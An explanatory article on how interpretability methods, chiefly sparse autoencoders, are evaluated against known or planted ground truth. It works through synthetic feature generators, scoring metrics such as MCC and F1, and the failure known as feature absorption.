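# Toy models and known circuits: the trade-off in evaluating interpretability methods

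## What it means to check an interpretability method against the truth

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. People design a network's training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that produce its behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for explanations in a network's internal states and computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

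Interpretability methods are hard to test because grading an explanation requires the correct explanation, called the ground truth, and nobody has it for a trained language model. Evaluators therefore use systems where they know at least part of the correct explanation, either because they built it in or because earlier researchers worked it out by hand. The value of a good score on such a system depends on what the method is supposed to find.

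### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, holds 768 of them per token between layers. When the model is partway through a French sentence, something in those 768 numbers presumably reflects that the text is French.

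In the simplest case, one neuron, meaning one of the numbers in a layer, stands for one property. Some neurons come close to this, but many others respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

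Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If "this text is French" has the direction w₁, then the network adds some multiple of w₁ to its activations when it reads French. The whole activation h is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

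h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Real networks may not represent features as directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature. Both points matter for evaluation, because a test that plants features as directions relies on an assumption that a real network might violate.

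If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, 768 numbers could represent at most 768 features. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not fully perpendicular. The smallest example in the survey by Shi and colleagues puts two features into a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A readout that takes a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is right whenever at most one of them is present. When both are present, they cancel to zero and the readout misses both. If each feature appears independently on one input in twenty, both appear on one input in four hundred, and this readout accounts for about 95% of the variance in each feature. A linear readout accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works well when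 features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear.

Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks trained on invented features (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). The networks arranged their feature directions in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several things, but so could other causes. For example, if two features each align with their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

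### Why a sparse autoencoder can fit well and still be wrong

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most popular tool for getting features back out of superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, and it has an encoder and a decoder:

Encoder: z = ReLU(Uh + b)

Decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ, by adding up the columns of the matrix D in the proportions that z gives. Those columns are the SAE's dictionary of directions. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

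Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero during training, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Designers usually fix each column of D at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser. Newer designs replace the penalty with other ways of enforcing sparsity, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents.

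Ideally, the columns of D will line up with the true feature directions w₁, w₂ and so on, but the loss doesn't include those directions. Sharkey and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary is large enough to give every data point its own latent. It would reconstruct each activation with a single active latent without explaining anything.

A milder case needs only two features. Suppose "French" and "legal language" have perpendicular directions of length one, and a French contract activates both at strength one. An SAE with a latent for each feature rebuilds the activation exactly, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with one latent for "French legal text", pointing halfway between the two directions, also rebuilds it exactly, but its penalty is √2, about 1.41. On French contracts, the loss is therefore lower for the SAE that merges the two features. Whether training produces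 this merged latent depends on how often the features occur together and how many spare latents the SAE has. But Shi and colleagues describe trained SAEs in which a specific latent takes over from a general one in some contexts, a fault known as absorption.

A method can also achieve low error by copying something that the network hardly uses. Squared error gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and these need not matter to the output. The same survey reports that Braun and colleagues found 593 latents near one high-variance direction in an ordinary SAE, but only two in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and some of its later activations. When the researchers replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first token, the model's output barely changed.

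It helps to be exact about what someone is claiming for a feature, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims:

- the activation carries some information about the feature;
- a given type of readout can recover the feature's value accurately;
- the method has found the feature's direction;
- the network behaves the same when the reconstruction takes the place of the activation;
- changing the feature changes behaviour by the route that the explanation describes;
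- the whole account predicts the results of experiments to which nobody fitted it.

Reconstruction error is closest to the fourth claim, and SAEs have fallen short even on that one. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The third claim is the one that requires ground truth about features, because nobody can confirm that a column of D matches w₁ without knowing w₁.

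### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit describes how a network gets from the features it holds at one point to an answer. It is the part of the network's computational graph that carries out a particular task. The graph consists of the network's components and the connections that pass information between them. A well-known example involves two attention heads, which are components that move information from one token position to another. When "Marie" appears in a text that has already contained the name "Marie Kowalski", the first head has marked each token with the token before it, so "Kowalski" is marked as coming after "Marie". The second head detects that mark and raises the probability of "Kowalski". Circuit discovery is the search for such structures, and its ground truth is the set of components and connections that the network actually uses for the task.

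The basic tool for this search is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures the effect on the output. Sharkey and colleagues use the example prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the Italian prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the French prompt, replacing the activation at one chosen place with the saved Italian one. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that place carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment doesn't detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city, so a patching result always depends on which pair of inputs the researcher compared.

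Researchers can also patch a single connection, so that one downstream component receives the altered activation while everything else in the network receives the original. They measure the connection's importance by how much this changes some measure of the output, typically the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points in the normal run and by 1 point with the connection patched, the effect is −3. Researchers repeat this across the network and keep the connections with large effects as a candidate circuit.

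### The dilemma

In October 2024, *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues) described two options for evaluating an SAE. The first is to use toy models or other proxies whose features somebody has defined in advance, such as synthetic datasets and networks that play chess or Othello, but the results may not generalise to real tasks. The second is to use a realistic task in a real language model and derive the true features from detailed knowledge of the circuit. The scarcity of that knowledge had confined such evaluations to small models like GPT-2 Small and to well-studied tasks like indirect object identification, which is working out which of two names should complete a sentence.

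Venhoff and colleagues had a reason to present the choice as stark, since they were introducing a method that replaces hand-made circuit knowledge with an automatic search. But broader reviews describe much the same risks. Sharkey and colleagues worry that a field that studies only small toy models, or selected subtasks of larger ones, will reward methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. Shi and colleagues write that a synthetic test shows whether a method recovers the features in data generated by a particular recipe. Applying the result to a trained network would require checking that the network's features behave like those in the recipe, and the network's features are unknown.

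Both halves of the dilemma, as Venhoff and colleagues state it, concern how far a result generalizes. Whether the standard of comparison is correct is a separate question. Suppose an SAE recovers nine out of ten directions that an evaluator planted in synthetic data. The evaluator knows the correct answer, so the only doubt is whether the SAE would do as well on a real model such as GPT-2. Now suppose an SAE trained on GPT-2 disagrees with the published circuit for some task. That circuit is itself a product of interpretability research. Either the SAE missed something or the people who mapped the circuit did, and the score doesn't show which. Even if the two agreed perfectly, the result would cover only one task in one model and might not generalize.

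A test on a realistic system can have a faulty standard, while the systems that offer a faultless one may be unlike any in use. Planting the answer guarantees a correct standard when the evaluator generates the activations directly, but not when a network has to learn from data that the evaluator has altered. The network may not use the planted property, as researchers in an older branch of interpretability found.

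### The same problem in feature attribution

Feature-attribution methods score the features of an input by how much they contributed to a prediction, where a "feature" is a pixel or a word, not a direction in activation space. Researchers faced the lack of ground truth for these methods years before they faced it for SAEs. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, observed that nobody knows which parts of an input matter to a model, and so built a dataset and models for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known in advance.

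Other benchmarks followed the same plan, including one by Adebayo and colleagues that showed dogs and birds against backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Its designers assumed that a correct attribution would highlight the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked this assumption in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by training a model on the same data. The model reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, and from both together. The benchmark could therefore have penalized an attribution method for correctly highlighting the animal.

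Their own design closes this gap by making the original image content useless for predicting the labels. For example, given X-ray images labelled as cancer or healthy, they would keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that relies only on the medical content then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, which is 50% when r = 0.5. They would then add a watermark to the images whose new label is "cancer". With r = 0.5 and enough test images to make luck negligible, any model that scores above 50% must be using the watermark, so a correct attribution method should place nearly all of its score on the watermark.

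Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment on photographs of easily confused bird species. They trained 100 image classifiers, each on a random pair of species and one of five alterations, such as a watermark, blurring or a shift in hue. They then tested five attribution methods on the roughly 70% of classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the methods consistently put its score in the altered region. The best was SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of features. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its score there, compared with 40% for a random map.

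The standard in this experiment is about as secure as such a standard can be. Its reach is another matter, and two of the same researchers said so. In Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, they call such tests "limited to the range of ground truths that could be induced". Their results on film reviews show how much the choice of planted mechanism can matter. They randomised the labels and then tied the new labels to a single inserted word, to an inserted sentence, or to small substitutions throughout the text, such as "the" for "a". They scored each method by the share of planted words among its top-ranked words:

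| Method | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete each word in turn) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would have called both methods nearly perfect. One method does better in the second column, and the other does better in the third. Nobody knows which column, if any, resembles what a model does with ordinary film reviews.

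Zhou and Shah also give a good reason to keep testing methods against planted mechanisms. The usual alternative is to delete the words that a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. A search procedure can optimise that measure directly, and theirs beat every established method on it. With a planted mechanism, the evaluator knows the answer and the method under test has no access to it.

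### What reviewers ask of a benchmark

Sharkey and colleagues want benchmarks that compare an interpretation with a ground-truth explanation. They suggest obtaining one by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, or by constraining training so that the network has to follow an explanation fixed beforehand. Shi and colleagues ask that the reference match the claim. For example, a test of whether editing a latent changes behaviour does not show that the latent is one of the network's own features. They also want negative controls, such as repeating an evaluation with an SAE whose dictionary stays at its random starting values. If the score hardly drops, it was measuring something other than the directions the SAE learned.

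Sharkey and colleagues borrow the idea of a model organism from biology, where many laboratories study the same fruit fly. A good model organism for interpretability would be an open network that needs little compute to run and represents a broad range of systems. Its training process and data would be public, and it would exist in several copies trained from different random starting points. They see no consensus on which networks to use, and they judge that those used so far, including GPT-2 and a small transformer that does modular addition, meet only some of the criteria. Requiring a known ground truth makes the criteria even harder to meet. GPT-2 is far closer to the systems people care about than a compiled program, which was never trained, but only the compiled program has a known ground truth.

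## How tests on synthetic activations are built and scored

Researchers can be surest which features a set of activations contains when they generate the activations themselves. This practice grew out of Elhage and colleagues' experiments on superposition. Each input to their small networks is a list of numbers, one per invented feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The list represents the activations of an imagined larger network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

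The toy network squeezes this list, x, into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimises the squared error on every feature, weighted by an importance the researchers chose. In one experiment, they gave the network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When all features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

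A model can represent more features if their directions overlap, but each feature then looks slightly active when an overlapping one is active. This causes little error when features are sparse and the ReLU removes negative values, as with the two features that shared a single number.

An evaluator could train an SAE on h and grade it, but could not use the list of invented features as the answer key. The five-feature network represents two, four or five of them depending on how sparse they are, so the evaluator would have to take the true directions from W.

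### An early test of sparse autoencoders

In their 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge avoided this complication by leaving out the network. They chose the directions themselves, added up a few at a time, and trained an SAE on the sums. According to a later walkthrough, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, they used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and generated about 15 million activations. They had thought it plausible that the SAE would reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions, and were slightly surprised that it learned very nearly the right ones.

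The SAE recovered the planted features well only when the weight on the sparsity penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary size was one to eight times the number of planted features. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reached low reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. Others soon repeated the experiment. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports one replication and mentions two more, by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

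To choose settings for a real model, the Conjecture team looked for signs of success that could be checked without knowing the true features. They settled on three: whether some latents never fire, whether the loss has a plateau as the penalty rises, and whether dictionaries of different sizes learn the same directions. On the planted data, all three seemed to indicate the right settings. On a language model with 31 million parameters, the patterns looked different enough that the team could not say whether it had found the model's features. The team listed possible reasons, including undertrained SAEs, background noise, features that are not single directions, and planted data with too little superposition. One member later wrote that he strongly suspected undertraining. Agreement between dictionaries may have been misleading even on the planted data. The walkthrough's author read the plots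 as showing the best agreement when one dictionary had only half as many latents as there were features. If so, choosing by agreement would have given the wrong dictionary size.

### A generator step by step

A generator is the recipe that turns planted features into activations. The plain version has four steps:

1. Choose the directions. For each feature, draw one number per dimension from a normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a unit vector wᵢ that is equally likely to point anywhere.
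2. Decide which features fire on this input. In the simplest case, feature i fires with probability pᵢ, independently of all the others.
3. Draw a magnitude cᵢ for each feature that fires, and set the rest to zero.
4. Add everything up: h = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + … Some generators also add a constant vector.

The evaluator runs through steps 2 to 4 millions of times, trains the SAE on h alone, and keeps the directions and magnitudes for scoring. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple generator of this kind, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs, so an average of 20 features are active per input. In the other, the rates range from about 0.0003% to about 6%.

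*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) turns the recipe into a standard benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 fire on each input. Random directions in that many dimensions are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04 between any two. But with so many features, the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. When a feature fires with strength 5, an SAE that projects the activation onto that neighbour's direction will therefore measure about 0.75 for the neighbour, even if the neighbour isn't firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with roughly 2,000 dimensions.

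Their main additions concern step 2, since features in real text hardly ever fire independently.

#### Correlated firing

The generator draws a number gᵢ from a standard normal distribution for each feature, and the feature fires if gᵢ exceeds a threshold. The evaluator chooses the threshold to set how often the feature fires. For a feature that should fire on 10% of inputs, the threshold is 1.28, because 10% of draws exceed that value. If the draws are independent, this is equivalent to flipping a weighted coin for each feature. If the draws for two such features have a correlation of 0.5, each still fires on 10% of inputs, but both fire together on about 3.2% of inputs, compared with 1% for independent draws.

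A full table of correlations between 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid needing one by building every gᵢ from the same 25 random numbers, mixed in different proportions for each feature, plus noise specific to that feature. At the benchmark's standard settings, the resulting correlations are weak, typically around 0.05 in size, which would move the joint rate in the example from 1% to only about 1.2%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that correlation matters less in their benchmark than superposition and hierarchy do. The Conjecture generator had already used correlated normal draws for the same purpose, and it also made some features fire more often than others.

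#### Parents, children and siblings

A golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a feature for golden retrievers should fire only when the features for dogs and animals also fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of their features in 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children, and set a child's magnitude to zero whenever its parent doesn't fire. This makes the child fire less often, so the generator draws it at a higher rate to compensate. If a parent fires on 40% of inputs and the child should fire on 10%, drawing the child at 10% would leave it firing on only 4%. The generator instead draws it at 10/40 = 25%, and 40% of 25% is the intended 10%.

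Sibling features in the benchmark exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. When several siblings would fire, the generator picks one at random and silences the rest. It raises the siblings' firing rates in advance to make up for these losses, but the correction is only approximate because it assumes that siblings fire independently. A child's magnitude also scales with its parent's, so a strongly active "dog" feature comes with a strongly active breed feature.

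#### Unequal frequencies

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. The benchmark's feature frequencies follow a similar pattern, from 40% for the most common feature down to 0.05% for the rarest. Common features are also slightly stronger, with an average magnitude of 5 for the most common and 4 for the rarest.

Only some of these settings are based on measurements. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of their activations to that of activations in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They acknowledge that they had no measurements to match for the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy.

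### How evaluators score the result

After training an SAE on the activations, the evaluator can compare it with the planted features in several ways. Below, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and dⱼ is the unit vector in the direction of its latent j.

Explained variance needs no planted features and is also the usual score on real models:

Explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

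Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always outputting the average. The score doesn't measure which directions the SAE used, and common features dominate it. A feature that fires independently with probability p and magnitude 1 contributes p(1 − p) to the total variance. This is 0.24 for a feature that fires 40% of the time and about 0.0005 for one that fires 0.05% of the time, so losing 400 of the rare features would lower the score less than losing one common feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained several SAEs that explained about 70% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the planted features.

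Nearest-direction cosine similarity compares directions. For each planted feature, the evaluator finds the latent that points most nearly the same way:

Recovery of feature i = the largest value of cos(wᵢ, dⱼ) over all latents j

The Conjecture team averaged this over all features and called the result mean max cosine similarity. They acknowledged that it ignores redundant copies, since it counts only the best latent for each feature. It also ignores latents that match nothing, so a larger dictionary has more chances to come close to each feature by luck. With the sizes that Korznikov and colleagues chose, 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions would score about 0.35. A score of 0.4 would be only slightly better than random there, though it would be impressive for a dictionary of ten latents.

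The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, allows each latent to count for only one feature. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1/K) × the sum of |cos(wᵢ, dⱼ)| over the matched pairs

K is the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller. For example, an SAE might have two latents for two perpendicular features, with one latent pointing halfway between the features and the other perpendicular to both. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the halfway latent, so the mean max cosine similarity is 0.71. The MCC can match the halfway latent to only one feature. The other feature is matched to the perpendicular latent and scores 0, so the average is 0.35.

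The choice of K matters when the SAE is small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of that size could reach an MCC of 1 while missing three quarters of the planted features. A smaller problem is that the absolute value in the formula makes a cosine of −1 count as a perfect match, although a latent that points in the opposite direction would subtract the feature when it fires.

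None of these scores checks when a latent fires. For that, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

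F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A latent that fires on every input has perfect recall but low precision. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so a feature that no latent matches doesn't lower the score. Because two latents can match the same feature, the benchmark also reports uniqueness, which is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

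F1 also counts any activation above zero as firing, however weak. Like the two cosine scores, it therefore doesn't detect when a latent's activations are systematically too small. The L1 penalty, the λ‖z‖₁ term in the SAE's loss, causes this shrinkage. A reader's comment under the Conjecture report gives a simple example in which one latent has to reproduce the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the latent's value. The loss is lowest when the latent's value is 1.5. Explained variance would reflect this shortfall, unlike the scores that use the planted features.

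### A wrong answer with a perfect reconstruction

A small example shows how the scores can disagree. Features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ and w₂, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Feature 1 fires on 40% of inputs, and feature 2 fires on 10% of inputs, only when feature 1 also fires. Each has magnitude 1 when it fires. In the benchmark's terms, feature 1 is the parent and feature 2 is the child.

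An SAE with two latents could learn w₁ and w₂, which is the correct answer. Or it could learn w₁ and the direction halfway between the two, (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and use the halfway latent whenever both features are present:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Correct latents | Alternative latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 30% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both | 10% | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |

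The alternative reconstructs every activation exactly, as the merged latent for "French legal text" did with French contracts. It also doesn't need an unusual encoder. The first latent can be ReLU((w₁ − w₂)·h), which is 1 when only feature 1 is present and 0 when both are. The second can be ReLU(√2 w₂·h), which is √2 when feature 2 is present and 0 otherwise.

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. Before multiplying by λ, the average L1 penalty is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the correct solution and 0.3 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.44, for the alternative. Training therefore favours the wrong solution. More generally, if the child fires on a share q of inputs, always with its parent, the alternative lowers the penalty by (2 − √2)q, which is positive for any q above zero. The alternative also has fewer active latents on average, with a mean L0 of 0.4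 instead of 0.5. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents instead of an L1 penalty would therefore gain too, because the alternative frees a latent for something else.

| Score | Correct | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Mean L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean L1 penalty | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.85 |
| Recall of the first latent | 1 | 0.75 |
| F1 of the first latent | 1 | 0.86 |

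The alternative's MCC is 0.85, the average of 1 for the first latent and 0.71 for the halfway latent matched to feature 2. An evaluator could easily take this for a respectable result. The first latent's recall is more informative. It is 0.75 because the latent fires on 30 of every 40 inputs that contain feature 1 and misses the ten that also contain feature 2.

The halfway latent's F1 depends on how the evaluator's code breaks a tie, because the latent has the same cosine with both features. If the code matches it to feature 2, it is a perfect detector, with an F1 of 1. If the code matches it to feature 1, its recall is only 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. The average F1 of this SAE is therefore either 0.93 or 0.63. A slightly stronger parent would tilt the latent towards feature 1, which would remove the tie and give the lower score, but the SAE would be making the same mistake in every case.

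### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure "feature absorption" because the specific latent absorbs the general feature's direction. An earlier post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty might push latents towards common combinations of features. Absorption is a particularly misleading case because the general latent usually behaves as its label suggests.

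Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a real model while looking for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The direction of the "short" latent contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, which made up the difference. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

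This discovery was possible because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. Nobody has a complete list of the cases where a latent that seems to track deception should activate, so a gap like the one at "short" could easily go unnoticed.

The case study showed that absorption happens, but its cause was still a guess. The researchers tested this guess with planted features, both in the paper and in a post called *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. They placed four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. Feature 0 fired on 25% of the inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then changed only feature 1, so that it fired only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was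 present, and a single combined latent fired at 1.42, about √2. The SAE recovered the two features that were still independent as cleanly as before. Chanin and colleagues also give a proof that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this kind of hierarchy.

This is a good use of synthetic activations because the experimenter can change the dependence between two features while keeping everything else the same. Some dependences in real text can't be changed, such as the word "short" starting with S.

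The post then varies the set-up and shows that absorption can be partial. When feature 0 varied in strength, a combined latent that always adds the two features in the same proportion could no longer fit every input. The SAE corrected for this by firing the latent for feature 0 weakly. On an input where both features had magnitude 1, that latent fired at 0.20 and the combined latent at 1.37. Their sum of 1.57 is still well below the penalty of 2 for the correct solution. An F1 score with its threshold at zero would count the 0.20 as a correct detection.

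In another variation, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. A combined latent can't fully reconstruct feature 1 when it occurs alone. The squared error is at least 0.5, which the latent reaches by firing at about 0.71. The SAE therefore had to trade accuracy on these inputs against sparsity on the others, and the result depended on the weight of the sparsity penalty. With a weight of 0.005, the latent for feature 0 still fired when both features were present, but at 0.61 instead of 1. With a weight of 0.02, it didn't fire at all. Absorption can therefore occur without a strict hierarchy if the penalty is strong enough, although *Feature Hedging* (2025) later described strict hierarchy as a requirement.

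The post also proposed tying the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent reads and writes along the same direction. The general latent can stay off when feature 1 is present only because its encoder and decoder directions differ. In the two-feature example, its decoder direction is w₁ but its encoder direction is w₁ − w₂, and the −w₂ term switches it off. With tied weights, a latent that writes w₁ must fire whenever feature 1 is present. Tied SAEs recovered the correct directions in the four-feature test and in a test with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was no longer perfect in the ten-feature test.

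When the researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, however, they still found something like absorption. They went back to planted features to find out why. *Broken Latents* reports that tying fails when the SAE has fewer latents than there are true features, whereas the four-feature test had one latent for each feature.

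## What synthetic tests found and how much depends on their design

Tying the encoder to the decoder eliminated absorption when the SAE had one latent per feature, but not when it had fewer latents than features. The results of larger synthetic tests depend just as much on the evaluator's setup. Two studies from 2026, one by Korznikov and colleagues and the other by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, differ on which SAE designs recover features best.

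Between them they tested six designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the active latents:

- The standard design uses a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it.
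- Matryoshka requires several nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes common, general features into the first latents.
- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits the part of the activation still unexplained.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues thought earlier synthetic tests were too easy because they typically had about two features per dimension. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so the researchers planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They otherwise made the task as easy as they could. Features fired independently, the SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents, and the target L0 matched the true average of 20.

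When all features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves training less room to find other solutions, but they didn't test this explanation. The result is a little surprising because the number of active features in their data varies, usually between about 15 and 25, and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, can't follow that variation.

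A rough calculation shows how incorrect directions can reconstruct most of an activation. Given 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.36 with it, ignoring the sign. Subtracting that component removes 0.36², or about 13%, of the activation's squared length. Twenty such steps would leave only about 6%, even if none of the directions were correct. An ordinary encoder can't search step by step like this, but the calculation shows that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence of correct directions when there are this many in so few dimensions.

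When features fired at unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, including those that fire on three inputs in a million. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43% of features, it would have found the features that account for about 99% of all firings. The most common 8% account for only about 55% of firings. The 43% figure therefore greatly understates how useful TopK's result is for explaining typical activations, though not for finding a rare feature.

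### SynthSAEBench's scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested every design on the list except TopK. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations from their benchmark of 16,384 features. They used target L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starting points for each.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, with average F1 peaking at about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost identically at an L0 of 20 or 25. In general, raising L0 increased the SAEs' recall and lowered their precision.

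For comparison, the researchers trained supervised probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from the true labels. Probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear readout can therefore detect nearly all of these features' firings despite the overlap between features, using information that the SAEs fail to use. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 but counted a latent as firing at any value above zero.

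It's also unclear whether an SAE of this size could reach a perfect score through ordinary training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a "perfect oracle" that scores 1 on both MCC and F1, but only because its builders gave it the first 4,096 true directions and the exact activations. A trained SAE with 4,096 latents has none left for the other 12,288 features. It can lower its squared error by mixing some of them into its latents, but this lowers its recovery score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think better designs should solve this problem, since they expect it in language models too.

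Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance but recovered features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the features were more crowded, and the other designs explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits chance overlaps between feature directions.

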